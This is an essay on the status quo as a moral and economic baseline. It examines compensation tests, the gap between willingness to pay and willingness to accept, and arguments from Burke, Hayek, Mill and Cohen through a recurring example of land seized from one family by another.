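Adam values one apple as much as two loaves of bread, and Eve values one loaf as much as two apples. Adam's score is therefore twice his apples plus his loaves, and Eve's is her apples plus twice her loaves. Each score only ranks that person's own situations, so adding the two scores together would be meaningless. An orchard policy produces 10 apples and 6 loaves, and a grain policy produces 6 apples and 10 loaves.

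| | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard policy | 4 apples (score 8) | 6 apples, 6 loaves (score 18) |
| Grain policy | 6 apples, 4 loaves (score 16) | 6 loaves (score 12) |
| Grain policy, if Adam gave Eve 4 loaves | 6 apples (score 12) | 10 loaves (score 20) |
| Orchard policy, if Eve gave Adam 5 apples | 9 apples (score 18) | 1 apple, 6 loaves (score 13) |

Suppose the orchard policy is in force. Switching to grain helps Adam and hurts Eve, but Adam could give her his 4 loaves and both would be better off than they were under orchards, so the switch passes the compensation test. The test doesn't require Adam to hand over anything, so he keeps his loaves. Going back to orchards would then help Eve and hurt Adam, but Eve could give him 5 apples and both would be better off than they are under grain, so going back passes the test as well.

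Scitovsky called this sort of result absurd and proposed a double test. A change passes if its winners could compensate its losers and the winners from the reverse change could not do the same. In the example neither policy beats the other on this test, which removes the cycle but gives no basis for choosing. Paul Samuelson argued in 1950 that one has to compare every distribution that each policy makes possible. The orchard policy can do more for Eve if Adam is to be well off, because he likes apples, and the grain policy can do more for Adam if Eve is to be well off. So one can't tell which policy is more efficient without first deciding how well off Adam and Eve should each be.

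Scholars disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes the legal scholar Richard Markovits, who thinks the paradox invalidates the test. Schmitz and Zerbe reply that reversals can occur only in very limited conditions. Both have a point. According to the New Palgrave entry, no inconsistency arises when relative prices stay the same. Building a county bypass barely changes them, but a land reform or the abolition of slavery can change the price of nearly everything. The test is therefore more trustworthy for small adjustments to the status quo than for the changes that a badly unjust one calls for.

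### Rich and poor valuations

The tests have another weakness. How much people will pay for something depends on how rich they are, and so on what they already hold.

Suppose that B today would pay at most $40,000 for the 60 acres, because it has only 10 acres to live on and can't raise more money without going short of food. A would want $50,000 for the land, so there is no sale. If the seizure had never happened, B would still hold the 60 acres. It would be richer and would want $80,000 for them, while A, with only 40 acres, would pay at most $45,000. Again there would be no sale.

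| Who holds the 60 acres | Least the holder would accept | Most the other family would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A, as today | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| B, had there been no seizure | $80,000 | $45,000 |

An economist who wants the land to go to whoever values it most will find that A values it most given today's holdings, but that B would have valued it most if nobody had robbed B. A popular version of an argument by Ronald Coase holds that if bargaining costs nothing, resources end up in the same hands whoever owns them first. This also requires that wealth doesn't affect what people will pay, which is false here.

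Kaldor's test always leaves the land with its current holder. B's $40,000 can't compensate A for a $50,000 loss, and if B held the land, A's $45,000 couldn't compensate B for an $80,000 loss. Economists later attached Hicks's name to a mirror-image test, under which a change passes if the losers couldn't have bribed the winners to give it up. *CBA Generalized* distinguishes the tests by how they measure a person's gain. Kaldor's test uses the compensating variation, which is the most a person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. The mirror-image test uses the equivalent variation, which is the least a person would accept instead of the change.

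Returning the land to B passes the mirror-image test, because A would pay only $45,000 to stop it and B would want $80,000 to forgo it. If B had the land, transferring it to A would also pass, because B could pay only $40,000 to prevent it and A would want $50,000 to forgo it. So whoever holds the land, a transfer passes the mirror-image test but fails Kaldor's.

I. M. D. Little proposed a remedy in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950). He thought a change was worth making if it improved the distribution of wealth and the losers couldn't profitably bribe the winners to oppose it. Returning the land to B satisfies both conditions, at least if it is better for the poorer family to have more. Moving the land from B to A fails because it makes the distribution worse. Little's criterion gives a sensible answer, but it distinguishes the return from the seizure by judging the distribution, and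 economists had introduced compensation tests to keep such judgments out.

### Paying and accepting in the laboratory

B would pay at most $40,000 to buy the land but would demand at least $80,000 to sell it, which illustrates the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Standard theory allows a large gap for something as valuable as a farm but predicts almost no gap for a coffee mug, because owning a mug barely changes a person's wealth.

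Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, who had run the snow-shovel survey, tested this prediction in experiments published in 1990. In one, they gave mugs that cost about $6 at the campus shop to a randomly chosen half of a group of 44 students, then let the students trade. About half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, since chance had given many of them to students who liked them less than some of the students without one. Over four rounds the students traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The typical seller wanted about twice what the typical buyer offered.

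A later experiment in the same paper included a group of "choosers", who could have either a mug or a sum of money. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or cash, so differences in wealth can't explain why sellers wanted more than twice as much. The three economists attributed this gap, which they called the endowment effect, to people's dislike of losing what they already have.

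Estimates of the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay vary widely. Horowitz and McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that willingness to accept was on average about seven times willingness to pay, with the largest ratios for things that people don't normally buy and sell. In 2014 Tunçel and Hammitt reviewed a larger set of studies and put the typical ratio at a little over three. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap for mugs disappeared when they trained their subjects, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. They suspected that earlier subjects had misunderstood the task. In 2011 Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the procedure and again found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets, despite giving their subjects the same training.

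These disputes concern how much of the gap is psychological. They don't affect the part that comes from wealth, which can be large for land or a livelihood. Whatever causes the gap, an official valuing the 60 acres must either ask what B would pay for the land, which treats A as the owner, or ask what B would accept to give it up, which treats B as the owner. Her choice can decide the result, and she can't settle it by surveying valuations.

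### Wicksell's condition

Buchanan took the idea of unanimous consent to taxation from Knut Wicksell. *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (Wicksell 1958), the English version of an essay from 1896, proposes that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and that nearly everyone should have to agree. Wicksell offered this as a practical way to achieve as much justice as people could attain, but he added that justice in taxation presupposes justice in the existing distribution of property and income.

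If this condition failed because some property titles were of doubtful legality or plainly contradicted modern ideas of equity, he thought society had both a right and a duty to revise them. He thought such a revision was too much to hope for if it required the titleholders' agreement. So although he did more than any other economist to put unanimity into the theory of taxation, he explicitly denied a veto to people in A's position.

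Wicksell's heirs have emphasised different halves of his position. According to *Wicksell and the Scandinavian and public choice traditions*, Buchanan's school and Swedish welfare economics both claim him as a forefather, though they have very different ideas about how much the state should do. Buchanan kept the unanimity rule but dropped the condition that the existing distribution be just. That condition is hard to apply, because somebody has to judge the distribution by a rule other than unanimity, and if people must settle that argument before they can vote on a lighthouse, the lighthouse may never get built. This is a reason to apply the condition roughly, perhaps only to glaring injustices, but a poor reason to drop it and give those injustices the protection that Wicksell meant for just holdings.

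### Is counting from existing holdings neutral?

A defender of the tests can say that measuring gains and losses from today's holdings avoids taking sides and doesn't endorse those holdings. Hicks compared people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles. He thought that an investigator who used his own thermometer was behaving like a prophet or a social reformer, not an economist.

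The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had already attacked a similar idea in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He was reviewing a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to keep the peace and enforce contracts but mostly to leave the economy alone. Hale argued that when the government protects a property right, it does more than prevent violence, because it also forces everyone except the owner to keep off the property, even if they would have used it peacefully.

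Hale followed this through for a worker with no property. The worker has to eat, and no law forbids eating in general, but the law of property forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else. He can't grow his own food or make goods to sell, because other people own the land and the machines. The law therefore leaves him to work on an owner's terms or starve. Workers can apply pressure too by refusing to work, and customers can by refusing to buy. Hale concluded that people's incomes depend on how much pressure each can put on the others, and that the law distributes many of the means of applying it.

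If B's children graze their sheep on the 60 acres, a sheriff will remove the sheep. The state is therefore acting when it leaves the fences where they are. Hale claimed only this much. He wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it", and that putting a factory under public officials or a union would merely transfer the power to constrain people. If the land were returned, the same sheriff would remove A's sheep.

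Hale has recently come back into fashion among progressive legal scholars and among conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarian, objects that his reasoning also applies to people's rights over their own bodies, which exclude others and are backed by state force. If refusing to donate a kidney is coercive in the same sense as fencing off a factory, calling an arrangement coercive doesn't distinguish it from arrangements that don't deserve criticism. This is a good objection to using Hale to condemn markets, but it doesn't make existing holdings a neutral baseline. If enforcing any right is coercive, enforcing the present ones is too, and their defenders have to justify enforcing them.

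Cass Sunstein took the argument into constitutional law with "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), an early statement of his attack on status quo neutrality. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. Sunstein thought the Court had treated the distribution of wealth and rights under the common law, the rules that judges had built up over centuries, as if it were part of nature. He considered this a deeper mistake than overriding an elected legislature, which is what critics usually complain about.

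Two U.S. Supreme Court cases on minimum wages relied on different baselines, and neither baseline was neutral. In 1923 the Court called a minimum wage a "compulsory exaction" from the employer for the support of a poor person, taking as its baseline the wage the worker could get in the market. In 1937 it upheld a minimum wage and said that without one the community was providing "a subsidy for unconscionable employers", because taxpayers had to support workers whose wages didn't cover the cost of living. The baseline in that case was a wage the worker could live on.

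Historians have questioned Sunstein's account of the judges. In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the legal scholar David Bernstein examined his claims that the Court thought the common law was natural, that it wanted to protect the existing distribution of wealth from redistribution, and that it gave up *Lochner* when it saw that its baseline was wrong. Sunstein later granted that his article wasn't a work of legal history, though he still saw a close link between the Court's rulings and common-law baselines. Bernstein's criticism concerns what the judges were thinking and has little bearing on the philosophical question of whether a common-law baseline is neutral.

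### Pre-tax income

The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel applied a similar argument to taxes in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). People who argue about fair taxation usually start with each person's pre-tax income and ask how much of it the state may take. According to *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, Murphy and Nagel object that this treats the pre-tax distribution as "presumptively just", so that only departures from it need a justification.

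In their view, property rights are created by laws and conventions, and the tax system is a central part of these. Suppose a surgeon with a salary of $200,000 pays $60,000 in tax. Without taxes there would be no courts to enforce her contract and no police to protect her house, and nobody knows what she would earn in such a place. The $200,000 on her payslip is a step in working out what the law gives her, though she may feel that the state has taken $60,000 of her money. People should therefore ask whether the whole system of property and taxes is just, which they can't answer by comparing each taxpayer's income before and after tax.

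This undermines the use of pre-tax income as a baseline that needs no defence. Some critics think it undermines too much. *Morals and Markets*, a review of the book, argues that this view of property leads to a state that its citizens' moral rights cannot restrain. A reviewer in the libertarian Mises Review finds the book inconsistent. Murphy and Nagel concede that a system of property must give due weight to individual freedom, and they have some sympathy for the idea that people need private property to express their personalities. But if individual rights require some private property, the reviewer says, the government can't rightfully tax that property away, so taxation has moral limits after all.

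The reviewer is probably right that there are some limits, but they protect less than he might like. They protect whatever property people need to be free, which could be a house and some savings. This would match what each person holds today only by coincidence. B, with its 10 acres, has a better claim than A under that principle.

Murphy and Nagel's view also has an awkward consequence for victims. If people own only what a just system would give them, B can't simply complain that A has B's land. It has to argue that a just system would give it more land, and a government could meet that complaint by giving B 60 acres somewhere else. Many people whose land was stolen would say that this doesn't address the theft.

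### Two replies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick complained that theorists of distribution tend to treat goods as if they had appeared from nowhere, when people have made them, bought them or received them as gifts. He argued that if each step in a thing's history was just, its present holder is entitled to it, and anyone who wants to redistribute it has to explain why that entitlement doesn't count.

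This is a serious answer to Murphy and Nagel, and it explains why the surgeon feels that the salary is hers. But it defends only holdings with a clean history. Nozick's theory includes a principle for rectifying past injustice, and he allowed that past wrongs might be great enough to justify a more extensive state for a time. In the valley everyone knows the history, and under Nozick's theory it invalidates A's claim to the 60 acres. Anyone who appeals to Nozick to defend existing holdings has to be willing to examine how people acquired them.

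Economists reply instead that the critics attack a claim nobody made. They say a Pareto improvement, which helps some people and hurts none, is always good, but a change can be good without being one. If a change hurts someone, the criterion doesn't settle whether it is good, and people have to weigh the gains and losses by some other standard. On this reading, the fact that returning the land isn't a Pareto improvement is no argument against returning it.

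The reply is correct about the logic, and most careful economists understand the criterion this way. An exception is the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that the requirement of unanimity shows government interference with trade could never increase social utility, since it always makes somebody worse off. He treated a sufficient condition as a necessary one. An official who is allowed to approve only projects that pass a compensation test must similarly treat passing as necessary, even if her textbook explained the test's limits.

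Even as a sufficient condition for an improvement, the Pareto criterion is more questionable than it looks when the starting point is unjust. Suppose a thief sells a stolen bicycle to a student who doesn't know it is stolen. The thief prefers the money, the student prefers the bicycle, and the owner, who has given up hope of getting it back, is no worse off than before the sale. Measured from the situation after the theft, the sale is a Pareto improvement, but hardly anyone would call it good without knowing more.

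The same can happen in the valley. A offers B 5 acres if B gives up its claim to the other 55. B is poor and doubts that any court will help, so it agrees. B now has 15 acres instead of 10, and A has 95 acres with secure title, which it prefers to 100 acres that could be challenged. Both families are better off than they are today, but B has lost its claim to 55 acres of its own land.

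## Inherited institutions as stores of knowledge: Burke, Hayek and known injustice

Welfare economists can count gains and losses from existing holdings without claiming that there is anything good about them. Conservatives in Burke's tradition make a bolder claim. They think that an old institution probably works better than it looks, even if nobody can explain how, and they make the status quo the default for that reason. Their argument appeals to evidence, so it doesn't need anyone's consent, and it has four steps:

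1. Old institutions contain practical knowledge that nobody could write down in full.
2. They came to contain it through trial and survival. People have tried many arrangements over the centuries, and the bad ones have mostly died out.
3. Reformers understand only part of what an institution does, so they can't foresee everything they will disturb.
4. Existing institutions therefore deserve a presumption in their favour.

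The rice terraces of Bali fit the argument well. Priests at the island's water temples had long set a calendar for irrigating and resting the fields. In the 1970s officials, who saw the calendar as only a religious custom, encouraged farmers to drop it and plant new high-yield rice as often as they could. Whole districts no longer lay fallow together, so pests had a constant supply of food and multiplied. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing later built a computer model in which coordination on roughly the scale of the temples produced the best harvests.

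### Burke and Hayek

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke attacked people who wanted to redesign a country from first principles. He thought that liberties and restrictions vary too much with circumstances to be settled by an abstract rule. He also suspected that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He called society a contract among the living, the dead and the unborn, which the living cannot dissolve when they like, as partners in a pepper and coffee trade can. This makes the living something like trustees.

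The economist Friedrich Hayek made two arguments that people often confuse. The first, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), is that most economically useful knowledge is scattered among people who each know a few local facts. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere use less of it without having heard of the mine. This is a good argument for letting people act on what they know, but it has little bearing on who should own what, because the price of grain would reflect what the valley's farmers know about their soil whether family A or family B held the 60 acres.

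His other argument, which he developed most fully in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79), concerns cultural selection. Some groups happened to follow rules that made them prosper, and those groups grew, attracted outsiders or found imitators, so their rules spread. Nobody had to understand why the rules worked. Hayek still allowed people to challenge inherited rules through what he called immanent criticism, which tests one rule by whether it fits with the other rules that people in the same society accept.

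Immanent criticism is more powerful than it sounds. In the valley, B is asking the village to apply the old rule that people must return what they steal, and A is asking for an exception. Such criticism is less useful against a society whose rules are all unjust in the same way, such as a caste system, because those rules may be consistent with one another.

### Chesterton's fence

The best-known version of the argument comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, in *The Thing* (1929). *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022), a post on a conservative blog, quotes the passage at length. In it, a reformer finds a fence across a road, can't see the use of it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can see its use.

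Muehlenberg aims the passage at progressives who want to tear things down. But Chesterton asked only for an inquiry, and he allowed that it could end in demolition. He wrote that someone who has learned what purposes an institution was supposed to serve may be able to say "that they were bad purposes". He thought Joan of Arc was especially justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them.

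When everyone already knows about an injustice, the inquiry into why an institution exists may not take long. The whole valley knows that A fenced the 60 acres to keep B's sheep off land A had just taken. Chesterton reasoned that fences don't grow by themselves, so someone must have thought a fence would be "a good thing for somebody", and in this case that was A.

However, people can know why something was built without knowing what it does now. A's fence may also keep cattle away from a cliff, though nobody intended it to. This is a problem for Chesterton's advice as well as for the reformer, because Chesterton assumed that a person can find out what an institution is for by going away and thinking. If Hayek is right that much of an institution's value is impossible to explain, thinking will often fail, and the only way to learn what the fence does is to take down a few yards of it and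 watch what happens.

### Survival and power

John Stuart Mill faced a hard case for the argument in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), since almost every known society had put men in charge of women. He accepted that the spread of a practice is sometimes a strong reason to think it useful, when people adopted or kept it as a means to a good end and on the basis of experience. Male rule would meet this condition only if societies had tried government by women, equality and various mixtures, and had settled on government by men because it made both sexes happiest. Even then, he added, those reasons might no longer apply.

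Mill wrote that the case for men's rule over women "rests upon theory only", because nobody had tried another system. He argued that men had ruled women from the start because they were stronger, and that lawmakers had turned this physical fact into a legal right.

Hayek could accept part of this, because selection in his theory doesn't require deliberation, but it does require variety. If every group follows the same rule, the success of some groups can't be evidence that the rule helped them. Mill overstated the uniformity, and he mentioned that Spartan women were freer in practice than other Greek women. Still, no society of his day had given women full legal equality, so there was very little historical evidence about how it would work.

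Mill also offered a rival explanation of why the system had lasted. He argued that people who gain legal power through physical strength rarely lose it until the strength passes to the other side. He compared men's power with absolute monarchy, which had survived for centuries in most of Europe even though it benefited one person at everybody else's expense. Every man, down to the poorest labourer, shared in the power over women, and he exercised it at home over people who could not unite against him. Mill therefore expected this system to outlast all the others, whether or not it was just.

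Some invented numbers show how much the rival explanation matters. Suppose that half of all new institutions are good for people generally and half are bad, and that 60 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones last two hundred years. An institution that has lasted that long then has an 86 per cent chance of being good (30 out of every 35 survivors). But among institutions that favour whoever controls the courts and the weapons, suppose 50 per cent of the bad ones survive, with the other figures unchanged. The chance that a survivor is good falls to about 55 per cent (30 out of 55), barely above the 50 per cent chance for an institution of unknown age.

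Competition between groups doesn't solve this problem. A group can expand and pass on its rules because it is good at conquest, or because it works its slaves harder than its neighbours work theirs. Buchanan, who did not want to impose reforms on anyone, also doubted that social evolution would reliably produce good institutions.

Bali is different because the farmers who followed the temple calendar would themselves have gone hungry if it had worked badly. They had strong reason to notice mistakes and some power to correct them. The presumption in favour of an old practice should therefore be weaker the more the people who run it can shift its harms onto others.

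### Complaints that nobody hears

Trial and error works only if news of the errors reaches someone who can act on it. Mill explained why violence by husbands often went unreported. A wife who complained was likely to provoke more violence. Even after a court had convicted her husband, the law put her back under his power, which Mill said it did to no other victim except a child. So wives seldom used the laws meant to protect them, and those who did often begged the court to be lenient afterwards. The number of court cases therefore made marriage look much better than it was.

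Those who do complain may ask for less than they are owed. Mill thought that people under a long-established power always object first to its abuses and only later to the power itself. When Simon de Montfort first summoned commoners to Parliament in the thirteenth century, they wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and royal officers, and none of them thought of dismissing ministers. Mill added that women faced a kind of pressure that slaves did not, because men wanted their affection as well as their obedience and had used the whole of girls' education to get both.

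Like acceptance in Buchanan's argument, silence is weak evidence for an institution when the losers can't safely object. It is also weak evidence against it, and a critic who treats both complaint and contentment as signs of oppression has made his theory impossible to test. How people act when they can safely speak or leave is better evidence, and Mill avoided the critic's mistake by relying on it. He pointed out that growing numbers of women had protested in writing ever since they had been able to publish, and that many thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote.

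Mill was willing to accept custom as conclusive against his view unless he could show that his "judge has been tampered with". That seems a fair test for any inherited institution. An institution can pass if its defenders show that people had alternatives to it and that those who suffered under it had some way to change it.

If the process that selected an institution was rigged, its survival is no reason to think it good, but something valuable may still depend on it. In Mill's time, inheritance and the care of children had grown up around the authority of husbands, and a reformer could have damaged them without meaning to. But ignorance of a reform's effects is not in itself a reason to expect bad ones. Mill expected gains, since a country that bars half its people from most occupations loses whatever the ablest of them could have done. Reformers' ignorance supports the status quo only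 if there is some reason to think that past selection favoured good arrangements, and in cases like this one the rigging removes that reason.

Mill also made an argument of the kind that Hayek later called immanent. He wrote that people in modern Europe had learned from a thousand years of experience to let individuals choose their own occupations, but only after the opposite policy had failed in almost every form. Nobody needed a law to stop weak-armed men from becoming blacksmiths. Apart from the throne, the legal disabilities of women were the one remaining exception to this freedom. So Mill could oppose one inherited rule by appealing to another that had a much better claim to rest on experience.

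### Burke on slavery and Hastings

Burke's own conduct is a useful check on what his argument implies, because he had no doubt that slavery was unjust. Around 1780, several years before anyone organised a campaign against the slave trade, he drafted a law to regulate both the trade and slavery in the West Indies, the *Sketch of the Negro Code*. Its preamble stated the aim of ending both as soon as possible without "great inconveniences in the sudden change of practices of such long standing". According to Smith, in *Edmund Burke's Negro Code*, nobody introduced the plan in Parliament, and it remained unpublished until fifteen years after Burke's death.

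Smith also reports that Burke spoke strongly for ending the trade immediately when the campaign against it began in 1788. In 1792 he sent the old plan to Henry Dundas, the Home Secretary, with a letter explaining why he preferred it. If the trade stood alone, he wrote, he would think complete abolition better than any regulation. But he expected planters to find slaves somehow as long as they were allowed to keep them, and he thought no law could improve an illegal trade. He wanted Parliament to deal with the trade and slavery together, and to correct the plan as it saw the effects.

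Burke's plan makes a serious attempt to obtain the evidence that slaves couldn't safely give. He observed that slaves had no way to use any legal remedy, and that most of their grievances would be against the masters who were supposed to look after them. He therefore proposed making the attorney general of each island Protector of Negroes, with power to hear slaves' complaints, start inquiries and prosecute. Inspectors would report to the Protector twice a year on the state of the slaves in their districts. Burke called the colonial assemblies' own reforms "arrant trifling" because they included no means of enforcement.

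Other clauses were harsh. A slave could buy his freedom once he was thirty, had three children born in marriage and held a minister's certificate of good behaviour. Two magistrates would set the price. He would be paying his master for himself, much as B would be paying A for its own land. If a man refused to marry, his master could give him more work or less food. Officials could sell a freed slave back into slavery if they judged him incorrigibly idle. The inspectors' instructions were to be those least likely to excite "unreasonable hopes" among the slaves. Burke told Dundas that the regulations could "owe little to consent", whether from planters or slaves, but only the slaves would have to wait for freedom.

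Burke wanted to delay emancipation mainly because he thought slavery had crippled people's minds, so that sudden freedom would be dangerous to them and to others. Nobody could test this while slavery lasted. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it made most former slaves serve an apprenticeship, which ended in 1838. Antigua's legislature skipped this stage and freed everyone at once in 1834, and the disorder that planters had predicted did not follow. Antigua was one small island, and most of the freed people still had to work for the same planters, but the result counts against Burke's case for delay.

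Burke was less patient with Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, whose impeachment he led from 1787. He accused Hastings of extortion and of plundering Indian rulers and landholders. Hastings defended himself partly by arguing that Asian rulers had always held arbitrary power and that he had governed as local custom allowed, which is an argument from inherited practice. Burke replied that nobody could have a right to arbitrary power or pass it on. He also pointed out that Indians had their own laws and ancient institutions, which Hastings had violated. He called the idea that right and wrong depend on place "geographical morality". The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

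Neither case suggests that Burke thought an oppression was less wrong because it was old. He wanted to act against Hastings at once but to end slavery in stages, apparently because he thought other people's lives depended much more on slavery than on Hastings. Punishing one official would disturb very little, whereas ending slavery would change the livelihood of everyone in the islands.

### Hayek on privilege

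Hayek (1960), in *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, praised conservative writers for understanding "grown" institutions such as language, law and morals, but complained that they admired free growth only in the past. He agreed that the case for caution and slow change in institutions is strong. But he objected that conservatives have no idea of where to go, so they can affect only the speed of change, not its direction. He wrote that leaving quiet things undisturbed might be a wise maxim for a statesman, but that a political philosopher can't accept arrangements merely because current opinion does.

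Hayek held that respect for established values could not justify using monopoly or the coercive power of the state to protect people of high status from economic change. Elites had to keep their position under the same rules as everyone else. Where governments had stifled free growth, he wanted "a thorough sweeping away of the obstacles". He also said that even people who approve of the same institutions should ask whether they approve because the institutions exist or because they are desirable in themselves.

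This shows that Hayek, the leading theorist of cultural selection, didn't think an institution's survival was enough to justify it. But it also raises the question of why he gave no presumption to the economic controls and social programmes he disliked. By 1960 many European countries had lived with them for decades, and he admitted that people had come to take them for granted. He would answer that governments designed them, whereas language and the common law grew without a designer. Most institutions, however, are a mixture of the two. Judges shaped property law case by case, parliaments amended it, and conquerors decided who would own much of the land. If Hayek can tell which parts deserve respect, he is using some standard other than age, and his critics may use their own.

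Like Burke, Hayek trusted some disruptions more than others. He believed that markets would adjust to sudden changes even though nobody could say how. Someone that confident about abolishing tariffs needs a special reason to worry about returning stolen land.

### Reforms that people can undo

The argument now rests only on the risk of unpleasant surprises, and an example shows how much that risk can justify. Suppose a known injustice does its victims 10 units of harm a year, and the government is planning over ten years. A reform would remove the injustice completely but has a 40 per cent chance of causing a hidden harm of 30 units a year. The table gives the total harm over ten years for several ways to proceed.

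| Choice | No hidden harm (60%) | Hidden harm (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reform that nobody can undo | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| Reform, then undo it after a year if the harm appears | 0 | 120 | 48 |
| Study for a year, then decide | 10 | 100 | 46 |
| Try the irreversible reform on a tenth of the country for a year, then decide | 9 | 120 | 53.4 |

If nobody can undo the reform, waiting is better, with an expected loss of 100 against 120 for reform. Reform becomes the better choice if the chance of harm falls below one in three. If the harm becomes apparent after a year and the government can then go back, the loss in the bad case is 30 for that year plus 90 for nine more years of the old injustice, or 120 in total. With a 40 per cent chance of harm, the expected loss from reform is then 48, less than half that of waiting, although the injustice, the hidden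 harm and the odds are the same as before.

The reversible reform remains better than waiting unless the harm stays hidden for more than seven and a half years, because each extra year before anyone notices adds 8 to the expected loss. Reversing the reform might also bring losses, but in this example they would have to exceed 130 before waiting became the better choice.

The fourth row, Chesterton's advice, does slightly better than the reversible reform, but only because the example assumes that a year of study reveals whether the harm is there. If nobody can articulate the relevant knowledge, the study will find nothing, and each year spent on it adds another 10 to the harm the victims suffer. The last row covers that situation with a trial in one district, which exposes a tenth of the country to a harm that may be permanent and lets the rest of the country learn from it. The trial more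 than halves the expected harm of a reform that would be too risky to introduce everywhere at once. Trials have limits, because some harms appear only when the whole country changes, but reforms that resemble something people have already tried are easier to judge, as the philosopher Gerald Gaus has argued about institutions in general.

The total number of units also doesn't show who bears them. The victims lose 10 a year for as long as the government hesitates, while the people who gain from the injustice lose nothing and may be the main ones asking for more research. A government can decide separately whether to wait and who bears the loss from waiting. If the village wants a year to find out whether returning the 60 acres would ruin the drainage, A can pay B rent for the land in the meantime. B then gets something for waiting, and A has less reason to want the study to continue.

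Uncertainty about hidden harm is therefore mostly a reason to reform in steps, make those steps easy to reverse, and listen to people who used to have no safe way to complain. It is a reason to leave a known injustice in place only when the reform can't be undone or tried on a small scale, the possible harm is large compared with the injustice, and people are likely to learn something by waiting.

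## Valuing existing things for their own sake, and the charge of status quo bias

The argument from inherited knowledge is that people should keep an old practice because it may work better than they think. But someone could also want to keep an existing thing while knowing that its replacement would be better. G. A. Cohen (2011) defended this attitude in *Rescuing conservatism*, although he spent his career arguing for socialism and equality. His view, which philosophers now call value conservatism, is that there is special reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something somewhat better could replace it.

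### Cohen's three ideas

Cohen's main idea was that people value particular things, and not only the value those things contain. Suppose a museum could burn a fine painting to get a slightly finer one. A curator who cared only about the total amount of beauty in the world would agree. Cohen thought that valuable things "command a certain loyalty", and that a curator who kept each painting only until a better one came along would be devaluing it. McPherson compares this to love in *Existential Conservatism*. Few people would swap a friend for a stranger with the same virtues and a better sense of humor.

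Cohen also thought that people may value things because of their own connection with them. He was attached to his favourite pencil eraser, though he didn't consider it especially valuable. Finally, he thought that people must accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit themselves. He called the attitude of mastery over everything repugnant and, at the limit, insane. He said little more because he thought the subject too deep for the essay.

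Cohen didn't mean to rule out every replacement. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprinted the essay, Bader (2013) says that one should replace a thing only if the new one is better by more than the extra value the old one has as an existing particular. If the painting is worth 100 and the extra value is 10, the new painting must be worth more than 110. Cohen didn't say how big the extra value is. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a Crooked Timber post about an earlier version of the essay, Harry (2007) quotes him declining to say how far this truth should give way to others. The size matters because an extra value of 1 would hardly ever change a decision, while 200 would stop most reforms.

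Cohen held conservative opinions only on matters other than justice. Conservatives like him want to keep what has intrinsic value, and injustice has none. He accused Conservative politicians of protecting the power of the rich while letting big retailers ruin the places those politicians claimed to love.

This limit fits Cohen's main idea better than it fits his eraser example. The eraser has no special intrinsic value either, so a lack of intrinsic value can't explain why it is wrong to cling to an unjust arrangement. A landlord may be as fond of collecting rents as Cohen was of his eraser. To exclude the landlord, Cohen needs a separate principle that people's attachments don't override what they owe to others. Almost everyone accepts that principle, but it comes from a view about justice, not from value conservatism.

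### Why favour what exists?

Bader's main objection is that the replacement will exist too. Once the museum has the new painting, that painting also gets extra value, which cancels out the extra value of the old one. Cohen could answer that a thing's extra value doesn't count until it exists, but that answer has a strange result.

Suppose a council has a town hall worth 100 and could replace it with one worth 105 or one worth 112. Any existing hall gets an extra 10 for already existing, so the old hall counts as 110. The council should build the hall worth 112, but it should prefer the old hall to the one worth 105. If it wrongly builds the one worth 105, that hall now counts as 115, and the council no longer has reason to build the one worth 112. This is a version of the entrenchment objection, because people who wrongly replace something gain protection for whatever they put in its place.

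Bader also asks whether existing bad things should count as worse than they are. Suppose a prison does 10 units of harm but counts as doing 12 because it exists. It would then be worth replacing with a prison that does 11, which would count as doing 13 once it opened. Repeating this would eventually make the prison unbearable. Cohen didn't discuss this problem, but he could avoid it by saying that people owe special loyalty only to good things, so an injustice counts as exactly as bad as it is.

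The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different example of someone who values particular things without being conservative, which Quigley (2024) reports in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*. Jill is a painter who wants to make new paintings but doesn't much care how much art there is or whether anyone preserves it. Quigley adds that she might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse.

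Scheffler therefore traced conservatism to the attitude of valuing. On his account, to value a thing is partly to be disposed to preserve it and to feel its loss. Someone who dislikes opera can see that an opera house is valuable without valuing it in this sense, and won't grieve when it closes. People can't be acquainted with a thing that has never existed, so the account explains why they favour what exists. It doesn't explain why anyone should preserve a valuable thing that nobody cares about.

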